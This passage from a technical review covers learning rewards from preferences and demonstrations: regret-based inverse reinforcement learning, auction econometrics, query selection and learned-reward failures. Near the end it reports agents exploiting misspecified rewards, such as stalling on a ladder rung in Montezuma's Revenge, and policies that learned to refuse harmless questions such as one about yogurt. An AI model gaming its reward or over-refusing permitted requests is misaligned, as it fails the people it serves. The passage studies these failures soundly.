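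Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that also don't use a reward model, on three simulated robots. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot for at least one segment length. It had the same viewing time as two of the methods and more than the third. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, SP3O needed 4.5 million answers, because each of its 100 updates used 900 pairs and the simulated labelers judged each pair 50 times.

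These labelers also had accurate foresight, because they estimated Q^π using the reward that the agent went on to collect in the recording. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works when labelers have good foresight, but it does not show that people have such foresight. In a second test, SP3O reduced the toxicity of a language model's text more than online DPO did and about as much as P3O, and its performance relative to both improved as the texts grew longer. The labeler in this test was a toxicity classifier that scored each sentence on its own, so the test did not involve the preference model's estimate of the future.

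### Which mistakes should labelers expect?

The right assumption depends on how the agent will learn. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and after the risky one it currently makes the wrong second decision 70 per cent of the time. A labeler who judges by current ability prefers the safe action. If the agent learns in small steps from fresh comparisons, that preference is useful for now, and it will reverse once the error rate falls below one half. Assmus and colleagues prove that segment scores based on the current policy give the right direction for improving performance on the whole task. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that feedback equal to the current policy's advantage also leads to improvement, though possibly only to a local optimum. The agent might learn to avoid the risky action before it has learned to make the second decision correctly, and new recordings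 would then seldom show that decision.

In a fixed dataset, the preference for the safe action remains after the agent has stopped making the error, so labelers should think of the finished agent. Dandekar and colleagues agree that labelers should assume optimal behaviour if comparisons are unlimited and free of noise and the agent can carry out any policy.

Training cannot remove some limits, such as a car's wide turning circle or a motor that sometimes misfires. We can treat these as part of the environment. An agent whose moves go astray 30 per cent of the time faces the same problem as a perfect agent on an icy floor, and optimal behaviour on ice already keeps away from the cliff. So for a fixed dataset, labelers should allow only for mistakes that training will not remove.

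Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about known limits and, when comparisons come in rounds, showing them the current policy between rounds. They add that the recordings must be representative, because choosing ones that hide failures would manipulate the answers. Even representative recordings from early in training will show many mistakes that the policy later stops making. With a fixed dataset, these mistakes could make labelers too pessimistic, which was the more harmful error in the grid experiment.

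### Can the answers reveal what labelers assumed?

One-step comparisons from a shared state cannot show whether the labeler expects optimal behaviour. A labeler who expects errors and prefers the safe action gives the same answers as one who assumes perfect play but cares less about winning. In general, subtracting the highest Aᵇ in each state from every Aᵇ in that state gives a reward function under which the regret model predicts all such answers equally well. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt have this form.

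Comparisons across states can tell the two apart. Suppose the labeler expects the agent to take the safe action and, if it reached the second decision, to choose wrongly 70 per cent of the time. The winning choice then has an advantage of 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4, and the safe action has an advantage of 0, so the labeler prefers a clip of the winning choice 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes regret has already concluded from other answers that both actions are optimal, and so predicts 50 per cent. The labeler gives the winning choice extra credit because it is better than they expected, much as people did with the badly behaved dog.

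A more direct test is an experiment in which the collector shows early recordings of the agent to one random group of labelers and late recordings to another, then gives both groups the same pairs. If their answers differ, expectations about the agent probably matter. It also helps to ask labelers how a clip will continue and compare their predictions with what the agent does.

### Signs of a mismatch after training

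If the trained agent follows the routes that labelers preferred but fails where those routes leave little room for error, the labelers probably expected too much of it. Long detours around dangers that the agent could handle suggest that they expected too little.

If an agent stalls just short of the goal, the observer may have made a different wrong assumption about how labelers choose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider labelers who choose by bootstrapped return (the reward in a segment plus the value of its final state) and an observer who assumes they choose by partial return (the reward in the segment alone). They prove that if the observer learns from one-step comparisons that start in the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The agent is then rewarded for being in a promising position,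 and can collect that reward repeatedly by staying there.

Their example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state and usually spends a long time there. An agent trained on the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and receives −1 per step, the worst possible average. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough, mixing even a little value into the reward causes this. They point to a similar failure in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

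Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward is much safer, because the advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. People in the delivery game underweighted the starting state, so a partial return model fitted to answers like theirs may subtract only part of that value.

Someone collecting preferences can check for this mismatch before training an agent. If partial return predicts labelers' answers well when two segments end in the same state and poorly when they don't, labelers are probably considering what would happen after the segments end. Using pairs that share both a start and an end state avoids most of the problem. For these pairs, partial return, regret, the belief-based model and bootstrapped return all predict the same answers, as long as moves are deterministic and labelers know where they lead. But such pairs are rare among random recordings, and the segments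 must be long enough to take different routes between the same two states.

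## Inferring rewards from behaviour by bounding its regret

Comparisons require someone to judge recorded behaviour. If the only evidence is the behaviour itself, an observer can still test a candidate reward function r by calculating how much the demonstrator would have lost if r were their goal:

demonstrator's regret under r = best achievable return under r − return achieved under r

The observer keeps each candidate reward function r under which the demonstrator's complete episodes have a small average segment regret.

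For example, a demonstrator in the eight-cell corridor with two exits starts in cell 3 and walks five steps to the right exit.

| Candidate weights (step, right exit, left exit) | Best return | Return achieved | Demonstrator's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 10, 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −1, 4, 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| −0.5, 2, 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate reward function explains the walk, which has zero regret under it. Under the second, the demonstrator should have gone left, so the walk has positive regret. The third is the second divided by two, which halves the regret without changing which behaviour is best. The walk also has zero regret under the last candidate, as any walk would.

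### The zero-reward problem

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy π is optimal. The condition is that no single change of action would improve on the policy in any state:

Q^π(s,π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s,a) for every state s and action a

A policy that meets this condition has zero regret from every starting state. The all-zero reward function always satisfies the condition because it makes both sides zero.

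Allowing a little regret makes this problem worse. Dividing the second candidate in the table by 100 reduces the regret from 2 to 0.02, so the candidate would satisfy a bound of 0.1 even though it favours the wrong exit. A bound on regret therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

One remedy is to require the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, made the margin larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. If walking left from cell 3 departs from the demonstration by two steps, we might require

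return of the demonstration ≥ return of walking left + 2

The first candidate passes because 5 ≥ −2 + 2, but the all-zero reward fails because 0 is less than 2. Multiplying the rewards by a large number would make any margin easy to meet, so the method also favours small weights. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) applied the approach to outdoor mobile robots and legged robots.

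According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, the margin method works poorly when the demonstrator is suboptimal. Someone who switches between two options earns an average of the two rewards, which cannot exceed both. No reward function can then give the demonstrator a margin over both options, so the observer has to allow some violations of the margin.

Another remedy is to normalise the rewards. In *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, Syed and Schapire (2008) assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward as long as the features are informative.

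Under this restriction, a demonstrator may have positive regret whatever the weights are. Suppose a driver scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while another policy scores 0.7 and 0.6. The other policy is better by at least 0.1 under any allowed weights, so the driver's regret is at least 0.1. Syed and Schapire's algorithm searches for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator, and the result can be substantially better than the demonstrator's own policy. To use the method, one must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

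### Allowing some regret

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B and picks A 80 per cent of the time. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B.

If d is positive, the person should always pick A and loses d on 20 per cent of choices, for an average regret of 0.2d. If d is negative, the person should always pick B, and the average regret is 0.8 times the size of d. An observer who assumes an average regret of at most 0.1 therefore concludes that

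−0.125 ≤ d ≤ 0.5

Under the zero-regret condition, d could only be 0, so the observer would have to conclude that the person is indifferent between A and B. The obvious explanation is that they prefer A and sometimes pick B by mistake or to try it out.

The logistic choice rule with temperature τ gives a single estimate, d = τ log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39τ, instead of a range. At τ = 1, the person's regret would be 0.2 × 1.39, or about 0.28, nearly three times the assumed limit. The estimate falls within the range only if τ is at most 0.36.

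| Share of choices for A | Values of d with regret of at most 0.1 | Logistic estimate at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.125 to 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 99% | −0.101 to 10 | 4.60 |
| 100% | −0.1 or more | No finite estimate |

The logistic rule requires assuming a temperature, and the regret approach requires assuming a limit on regret. Neither can be inferred from the choices. The logistic rule always implies that the person prefers the option they pick more often, while the regret limit allows that they slightly prefer B and pick A out of habit. The regret limit also makes no assumption about the pattern of mistakes, so it suits people who are still learning. Someone who tries B for 20 rounds and then settles on A for 80 has the same average regret as someone who picks B at random a fifth of the time.

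In tasks with several steps, the logistic rule no longer determines a single reward function either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations in a second environment or under a second discount factor can resolve the ambiguity.

### Grading reward functions by regret

A fixed limit on regret divides reward functions into those that fit the behaviour and those that do not. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead propose treating compatibility as a matter of degree, where a reward function is more compatible with the behaviour the lower the demonstrator's regret under it.

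In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup.

| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Demonstrator's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The zero-regret condition rejects all three candidates, although the first is almost right about the muffin and the second is badly wrong.

Grading reward functions by regret also makes large problems manageable. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the set of zero-regret reward functions requires observing the demonstrator in every state. Their proof uses a task with two actions, where the first earns the same unknown reward θ in every state and the second earns nothing. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 gives zero regret. If they take the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 gives zero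 regret, so an observer who skips that state gets the wrong set.

With 1,000 equally likely starting states and θ = 1, the single exception raises the demonstrator's average regret by only 0.001, so an observer can estimate the regret accurately from a sample of states.

The algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues developed, CATY-IRL, works in two phases. It first explores the environment without a reward function, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward function it might receive later. Given a candidate, it then

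1. estimates the best achievable return by planning with the exploration data,
2. estimates the demonstrator's return by averaging the candidate's rewards over the recorded trajectories, and
3. subtracts the second estimate from the first and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

If the error in the estimated regret is at most ε, the algorithm can misjudge only candidates whose true regret is within ε of the threshold. When the rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states. A fixed dataset is harder to work with because it may not cover the actions required to estimate the best return. Lazzati and colleagues define more cautious versions of the grade for that case.

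A reward function under which the behaviour has low regret may still be unsafe to act on. The behaviour has the same regret under candidates 1 and 3, but an agent trained on candidate 1 would serve cake and an agent trained on candidate 3 would serve soup. The demonstrator chose neither dish, so the behaviour gives no information about which is better. The next section covers the loss from acting on a wrong inference, which is a separate quantity.

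The grade also depends on the scale of the rewards, and the all-zero reward still gets a perfect grade. An earlier paper on the same framework, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), considers a multiplicative version. A ratio would not depend on scale. For example, the demonstrator achieves 99 per cent of the best return under candidate 1, and still does if we halve all of that candidate's rewards. But adding a constant to every reward would change the ratio, and the ratio is undefined when the best return is zero.

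If the observer knows that the demonstrator is imperfect, a lower bound on the regret can help as well as an upper bound. Lazzati and colleagues define a version of the grade that measures how far the regret lies outside a known interval. For the person who picks A 80 per cent of the time, a regret between 0.05 and 0.1 means that d is either between 0.25 and 0.5 or between −0.125 and −0.0625. This rules out d = 0, and therefore the all-zero reward, but does not show which option the person prefers.

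### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators of different abilities can provide information that an expert alone cannot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing company with recordings of professionals, test drivers and trainees. The paper assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows a limit on how much worse each of the others performs.

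Suppose the expert always picks A, and let d be the reward for A minus the reward for B. The expert's choice shows that d is at least 0, but not how large it is. If a second person always picks B and loses at most 0.1 by it, d must lie between 0 and 0.1. The second person is informative because they behave differently from the expert and still do nearly as well. Another person who always picked A would add nothing, and neither would someone whose loss was limited only by the range of possible rewards.

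*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that demonstrators be experts. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on their regret, and the observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding demonstrators can therefore only narrow the set. If the limits are correct, the true reward function remains in it.

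They prove two results about how close the remaining reward functions come to making the truly optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal. The second applies even if no demonstrator is good overall, as long as their combined behaviour rules out every badly wrong reward function.

Their grid experiment illustrates the second result. The grid has 400 cells and 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows only one of them. Under a reward function that makes shortcut 7 a bad choice, the demonstrator who takes it has high regret, even though that demonstrator doesn't use the other 19. A method that assigns high rewards to frequent behaviour undervalues each shortcut, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore it.

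The researchers measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps. Their baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a logistic-type model to all the demonstrations at once.

| Demonstrators | Method | With one demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Regret limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
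| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | Regret limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

This measure has the same weakness as the zero-regret condition, since a reward function that gave the same reward for every action in every state would score a perfect 0. The researchers require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere but still allows an equal positive reward everywhere.

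They instead avoid it when they select a reward function from the set, by choosing the one that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. In the example with A and B, a random chooser picks A half the time, so the difference is 0.3d and the rule selects d = 0.5, the top of the range. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose a less extreme choice, the centre of the set, which is about 0.19 for the range from −0.125 to 0.5. An agent would pick A under either rule, but the two rules could lead to different decisions if picking A carried a penalty of 0.3.

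A second experiment tested whether the inferred scores were higher for good behaviour than for slightly flawed behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculation tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools correctly. The inferred score ranked the correct answer above a near-correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant score would achieve.

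The inferred rewards depend on the declared limits on regret. If the person who picks A 80 per cent of the time values A at 2 more than B, their regret is 0.4, so a declared limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward function. A very generous limit excludes almost no reward functions. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. They leave a more principled method to future work.

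### Inferring what bidders will pay

In the example with A and B, each option's value stays the same from round to round. In an auction, the best bid depends on rivals' bids, which may change at any time. Economists have traditionally inferred bidders' values by assuming an equilibrium, in which each bidder's bid is the best response to everyone else's. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders learn well enough to have low hindsight regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned them much more on average.

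In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In one example, the highest rival bid is 4 in half the rounds and 8 in the other half, and the bidder we observe always bids 6. This bidder wins half the rounds at a price of 4, so if they value the item at v, they earn (v − 4)/2 per round on average.

Only bidding below 4 or above 8 would change the payoff. Bidding below 4 would lose every round and earn 0, which would improve the payoff by (4 − v)/2 if v is below 4. Bidding above 8 would also win the other rounds at a price of 8, which would improve the payoff by (v − 8)/2 if v is above 8. Regret is therefore zero for values of v from 4 to 8, and at most 0.5 for values from 3 to 9.

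An observer who assumes equilibrium would usually conclude that v is exactly 6, because bidding one's true value is always a best strategy in this auction. The regret assumption gives a wide range because the bidder never faces a price between 4 and 8. If the highest rival bid were 4, 5, 7 or 8 equally often, the zero-regret range would shrink to between 5 and 7. The range that allows a regret of up to 0.5 would shrink only to between 3.5 and 8.5.

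The zero-reward problem does not arise here because the bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay, and the observer knows the payments. A bidder with a value of 0 who kept paying 4 in half the rounds would have an average regret of 2 per round. The known payments set the scale of the rewards, whereas an observer of the corridor has to assume one.

Nekipelov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to advertisements beside search results. For each alternative fixed bid b, let ΔP(b) be the change in the advertiser's average probability of a click and ΔC(b) the change in average cost. A value per click v is consistent with a regret of at most ε if

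v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every b

In the example above, with winning in place of a click, a bid over 8 has ΔP = ½ and ΔC = 4, so v ≤ 8 + 2ε. A bid below 4 has ΔP = −½ and ΔC = −2, so v ≥ 4 − 2ε. Nekipelov and colleagues call the pairs of v and ε that satisfy every inequality the rationalizable set. They show that estimating this set takes only slightly more data than a comparable method that assumes equilibrium needs.

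They examined one week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing, all of whom changed their bids often. Each advertiser had many listings, each with its own bid. For each listing, the researchers chose the value that gave the smallest regret relative to the best fixed bid's payoff.

Advertisers bid about 60 per cent of their inferred value on average. Bidding below value is sensible in this kind of auction, because a lower bid can win a worse position at a much lower price. Almost 30 per cent of listings had a regret of practically zero or less. Hindsight regret can be negative because someone who changes bids at the right times can beat every fixed bid. For the other listings, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. *Learning and Trust in Auction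 Markets* (2017) applied the method to frequent bidders in six more markets.

Nobody outside these companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the Bing data could not show whether the inferred values were right. High regret could also mean that an advertiser was bidding badly or that the value of a click had changed during the week.

### Tests with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people whose values they had assigned. In each of 24 sessions, five players competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the sessions used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule common among search engines, and half used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always a best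 strategy.

The players never settled into an equilibrium. They kept changing their bids, and did so more often as the game went on, even under VCG. Their regret fell over time, as the learning assumption predicts.

Nisan and Noti then estimated each player's value from the second half of the session. Under VCG, choosing the value with the least regret gave a typical error of 23.4 per cent, the same as averaging the player's bids. Under GSP, the error was 25.5 per cent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the method with 30.6 per cent error was statistically significant. The regret method therefore did at least as well as the others with a weaker assumption, but none of the methods was very accurate.

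Most of the error came from players with low values. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50 per cent. The low-value players bid too much, apparently because playing well meant accepting the worst positions. Since Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, differences in ability cannot explain this. The overbidding led all the methods to overestimate these players' values. Under GSP, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average.

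This is a problem for any method that assumes the same regret limit for everyone. A limit that suits the high-value players would exclude the true values of many low-value ones.

### Weighting values by their regret

In a second paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), the researchers replaced the value with the least regret by a weighted average of all candidate values:

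estimate = Σ v exp(−λ regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ regret(v))

The parameter λ sets how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. This weighting resembles the logistic choice rule, but it applies to the player's whole history instead of to each choice.

The example of the person who picks A 80 per cent of the time shows why the average can help. Regret is lowest at d = 0, but it rises four times as fast below 0 as above it, so positive differences receive more weight in the average. If all differences are equally plausible beforehand, the weighted average is 3.75/λ. At λ = 10, where an extra 0.1 of regret reduces the weight by a factor of e, the estimate is 0.375. This is within the range from −0.125 to 0.5, and its positive sign correctly reflects that the person usually picks A.

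Nisan and Noti illustrate the method with a two-player game that people played for 200 rounds. They hide one payoff, x, whose true value is 10. The equilibrium method estimates x at 13.7, and the whole number with the least regret is 13. Regret rises steeply above 13 and slowly below it, so the weighted average is lower, at 10.2 with λ = 3.

They compared the methods on 108 sessions of such games that other researchers had run, and on their own auctions. The table gives the root-mean-square error.

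| Data | Equilibrium | Least regret | Weighted by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 (two methods) | 8.02 | 5.09 |

The weighted average was significantly better on both datasets, and its advantage held for a wide range of λ. It came within 6 coins of the true value for 82 per cent of bidders under either auction rule, compared with 57 to 63 per cent for the least-regret method.

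Part of this gain may come simply from averaging over a range of candidates, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, since the assigned values were spread evenly around 33 coins. Guessing 33 for everyone would give an error of about 8.5, which is better than both equilibrium methods under GSP and only slightly worse than the least-regret method. The weighted average is far more accurate than that guess, so it does extract information from the bids. It also helps with the low-value players, because their regret rises more slowly below the least-regret value than above it, which moves the estimate down towards their true value.

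## Using regret to choose questions and to judge an inferred reward

An observer who infers a reward function usually wants to act on it. If the inference is wrong, the cost is the regret of the resulting policy, measured with the true rewards:

regret of acting on an inference = true return of the best policy − true return of the policy chosen under the inferred reward

In the example of the muffin, the cake and the soup, serving soup to someone who likes cake best has a regret of 1.

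The observer can't calculate this loss without the true reward function, but can calculate how large it might be given the answers so far. The observer can use that figure to decide what to do now, what to ask next and when to stop asking.

### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, aim to ask only as many questions about the rewards as they need to find a good policy. They keep every reward function consistent with the answers so far. For each policy, they find the reward function under which it has the most regret, then choose the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. If that regret is still too high, they ask another question and repeat the calculation.

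For example, a hospital robot can make deliveries through the wards, which is fast but noisy, through the garden, which is slow but quiet, or through the basement. The observer has narrowed the candidates for the staff's reward function to A, which gives speed the most weight, and B, which gives quiet the most weight.

| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Maximum regret |
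|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Basement | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Garden | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The basement route minimises the maximum regret, at 2, although it is not the best route under either candidate. Maximising the average return, with A and B equally likely, selects the wards instead. Maximising the worst-case return selects the garden, because its return is never below 2, but its regret is 8 if A is correct.

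A question is useful if it lowers the minimax regret. Asking the staff to choose between the wards and the garden would show which candidate is right and reduce the minimax regret from 2 to 0. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, such as "Is the reward for this step at least 5?". One rule for choosing a query is to ask about the midpoint of the reward with the widest remaining range. Another first weights each range by how often that step is taken by the current policy or by the policy against which its regret is largest. The second rule avoids questions about parts of the environment that neither policy visits.

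The calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of policies that could be optimal is usually very large. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier keep a smaller set of these policies and add or remove some as answers come in. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to candidates that can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

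### Why the most informative question may not be the best

A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function the most. Suppose the hospital observer has a third candidate, C, under which the wards are worth 10, the garden 9 and the basement 8. The observer considers A 50 per cent likely, and B and C 25 per cent likely each.

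| Question | Answer under A | Answer under B | Answer under C | Information gain | Highest minimax regret left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards or garden? | Wards | Garden | Wards | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Basement or garden? | Basement | Garden | Garden | 1 bit | 1 |

The second question gives more information about the reward function, but the first always determines which route to take. The first question cannot distinguish A from C, but this doesn't affect the choice of route because the wards are best under both.

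*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) turns this idea into a method for robots. The method samples many candidate reward functions and finds the best path for each. It then looks for two candidates that are both likely given the user's answers so far, and whose best paths would do badly under each other's rewards. The user compares those two paths. In the hospital example, the user always compares the wards with the garden, because the basement is not the best route under any candidate. The method uses regret only to choose questions, and it assumes that users compare paths by total cost.

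Wilde and colleagues compared their method with one that maximises information gain. In each of three tasks, simulated users answered ten questions, and the researchers measured how much worse the learned path was than the user's best path.

- In a driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well, although information gain recovered the weights more accurately.
- In a driving task with more features, the regret method had almost no error in three quarters of runs by the eighth question. The median error with information gain was still about 5 per cent after ten.
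- In a navigation task with 19 features, the regret method found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. Information gain still had an average error of about 15 per cent after eight. Both methods recovered the weights equally poorly.

The last result shows most clearly that an observer can learn what to do without learning the reward function. The regret method's questions were also easier to answer, because two paths with high regret under each other's rewards differ a lot in cost. In the first driving task, simulated users picked the lower-cost path 94 per cent of the time with the regret method and 84 per cent with information gain. In the second, the figures were 96 and 92 per cent.

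The researchers left a study with real users to future work. The method also depends on which candidate reward functions it samples, much as the successor-feature algorithm depends on its set of policies. If none of the 200 sampled functions is close to the user's, the method cannot generate a question that would reveal this.

### Asking for information about regret

The two approaches can be combined. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses where to ask an expert for a demonstration based on the expected information gain about the regret of the current policy's actions, rather than about the rewards. For each state, the method tracks whether the policy's action is best, nearly best or clearly worse than an alternative.

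They prove that this eventually produces a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, even if the expert makes mistakes. The guarantee is very loose. For nine states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a fairly noisy expert (a rationality parameter of 2), and a 90 per cent chance of a regret below 0.1, their formula allows for about 47 billion demonstrations. In practice, a version of the method that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret within 50 single-action demonstrations, on random grids of 100 cells with only two possible starting cells. The unweighted version did no better than a method that asks for information about the rewards.

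On 64-cell grids where the agent could start anywhere, asking about rewards and asking about regret worked about equally well. So asking about regret helps most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the decision. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same principle to decide which individual rewards to have labelled. Its bound on the policy's regret depends on the uncertainty about rewards in the states the optimal policy visits, so the method tries to reduce it.

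### When the options change

An observer who chooses questions by regret deliberately leaves some things unlearned, which becomes a problem if the available policies change. Suppose the hospital staff choose the wards over the garden, which rules out B, and the wards then close to robots. The basement is now best under A and the garden under C, but the observer cannot tell whether A or C is right. The maximum regret is 1 for choosing the basement and 6 for choosing the garden. Asking the staff to choose between the basement and the garden, the more informative question, would have shown which reward was right.

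Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, wanted to learn how people weigh six outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They avoid standard minimax regret because the feasible policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice, and low regret over one set of policies does not guarantee low regret over another. An accurate estimate of the weights can still be used when the set of policies changes.

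Minimax regret can also produce such an estimate if the calculation includes every combination of outcomes, even infeasible ones. But in simulations it needed more questions than Zilberstein and colleagues' method, which took about 40 per person with real participants. Regret is therefore a good way to choose questions when the observer knows which decisions the answers will inform. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* similarly defines the value of new feedback relative to the intended use of the reward function.

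### Good predictions and bad decisions

After the last question, the observer has to judge the inferred reward function. A reward function can pass the obvious test, predicting choices that were not used to fit it, and still lead to a poor policy, because the policy may reach states that the data do not cover.

In the eight-cell corridor with two exits, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the right exit gives 10, and the left exit gives −20. The inferred reward function is correct except that it gives 20 for the left exit.

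| Walk from cell 2 | True return | Return under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps to the right exit | 4 | 4 |
| One step to the left exit | −21 | 19 |

An agent trained on the inferred rewards takes the left exit and has a regret of 25. If only one recorded step in 1,000 enters that exit, the average error in the rewards is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A test with random pairs of single steps would include the exit about once in 500 pairs.

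*The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the data give every possible step some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward function to stay within that error and still make a bad policy optimal. This can happen whenever some bad policy takes only steps that the data almost never contain.

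Both results hold in the corridor. The agent avoids the left exit if the inferred reward there is below 5, that is, if the error is below 25. If the other rewards are correct, an average error below 0.025 therefore guarantees the right decision. If only one recorded step in 10,000 enters the exit, the average error has to be below 0.0025, so no single error threshold is safe for every dataset. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

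More comparisons do not necessarily help if they cover the same feature differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true weights, but only when error is measured in a way that gives more weight to the feature differences the comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

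Their remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return over all reward functions that fit the data reasonably well. If the data allow any reward from −30 to 20 for the left exit, the worst-case return is −31 for going left and 4 for going right, so a pessimistic agent goes right. Minimax regret also selects going right, because its maximum regret is 15, compared with 35 for going left. The two rules can also lead to different choices, as in the first hospital table, where pessimism selects the garden. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can do as well as any policy that the data cover thoroughly, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

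In language models too, a reward model that predicts well can lead to poor decisions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's responses differ from those produced by the model being trained. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores for refusing to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness learned to refuse such questions, but a second reward model that was not used in training penalised these refusals.

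### Distances between reward functions

Even when the true reward function is available, as in a simulation, subtracting it from the inferred one gives a misleading comparison. Doubling all the rewards changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid this. The calculation has three steps:

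1. Remove the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, namely potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
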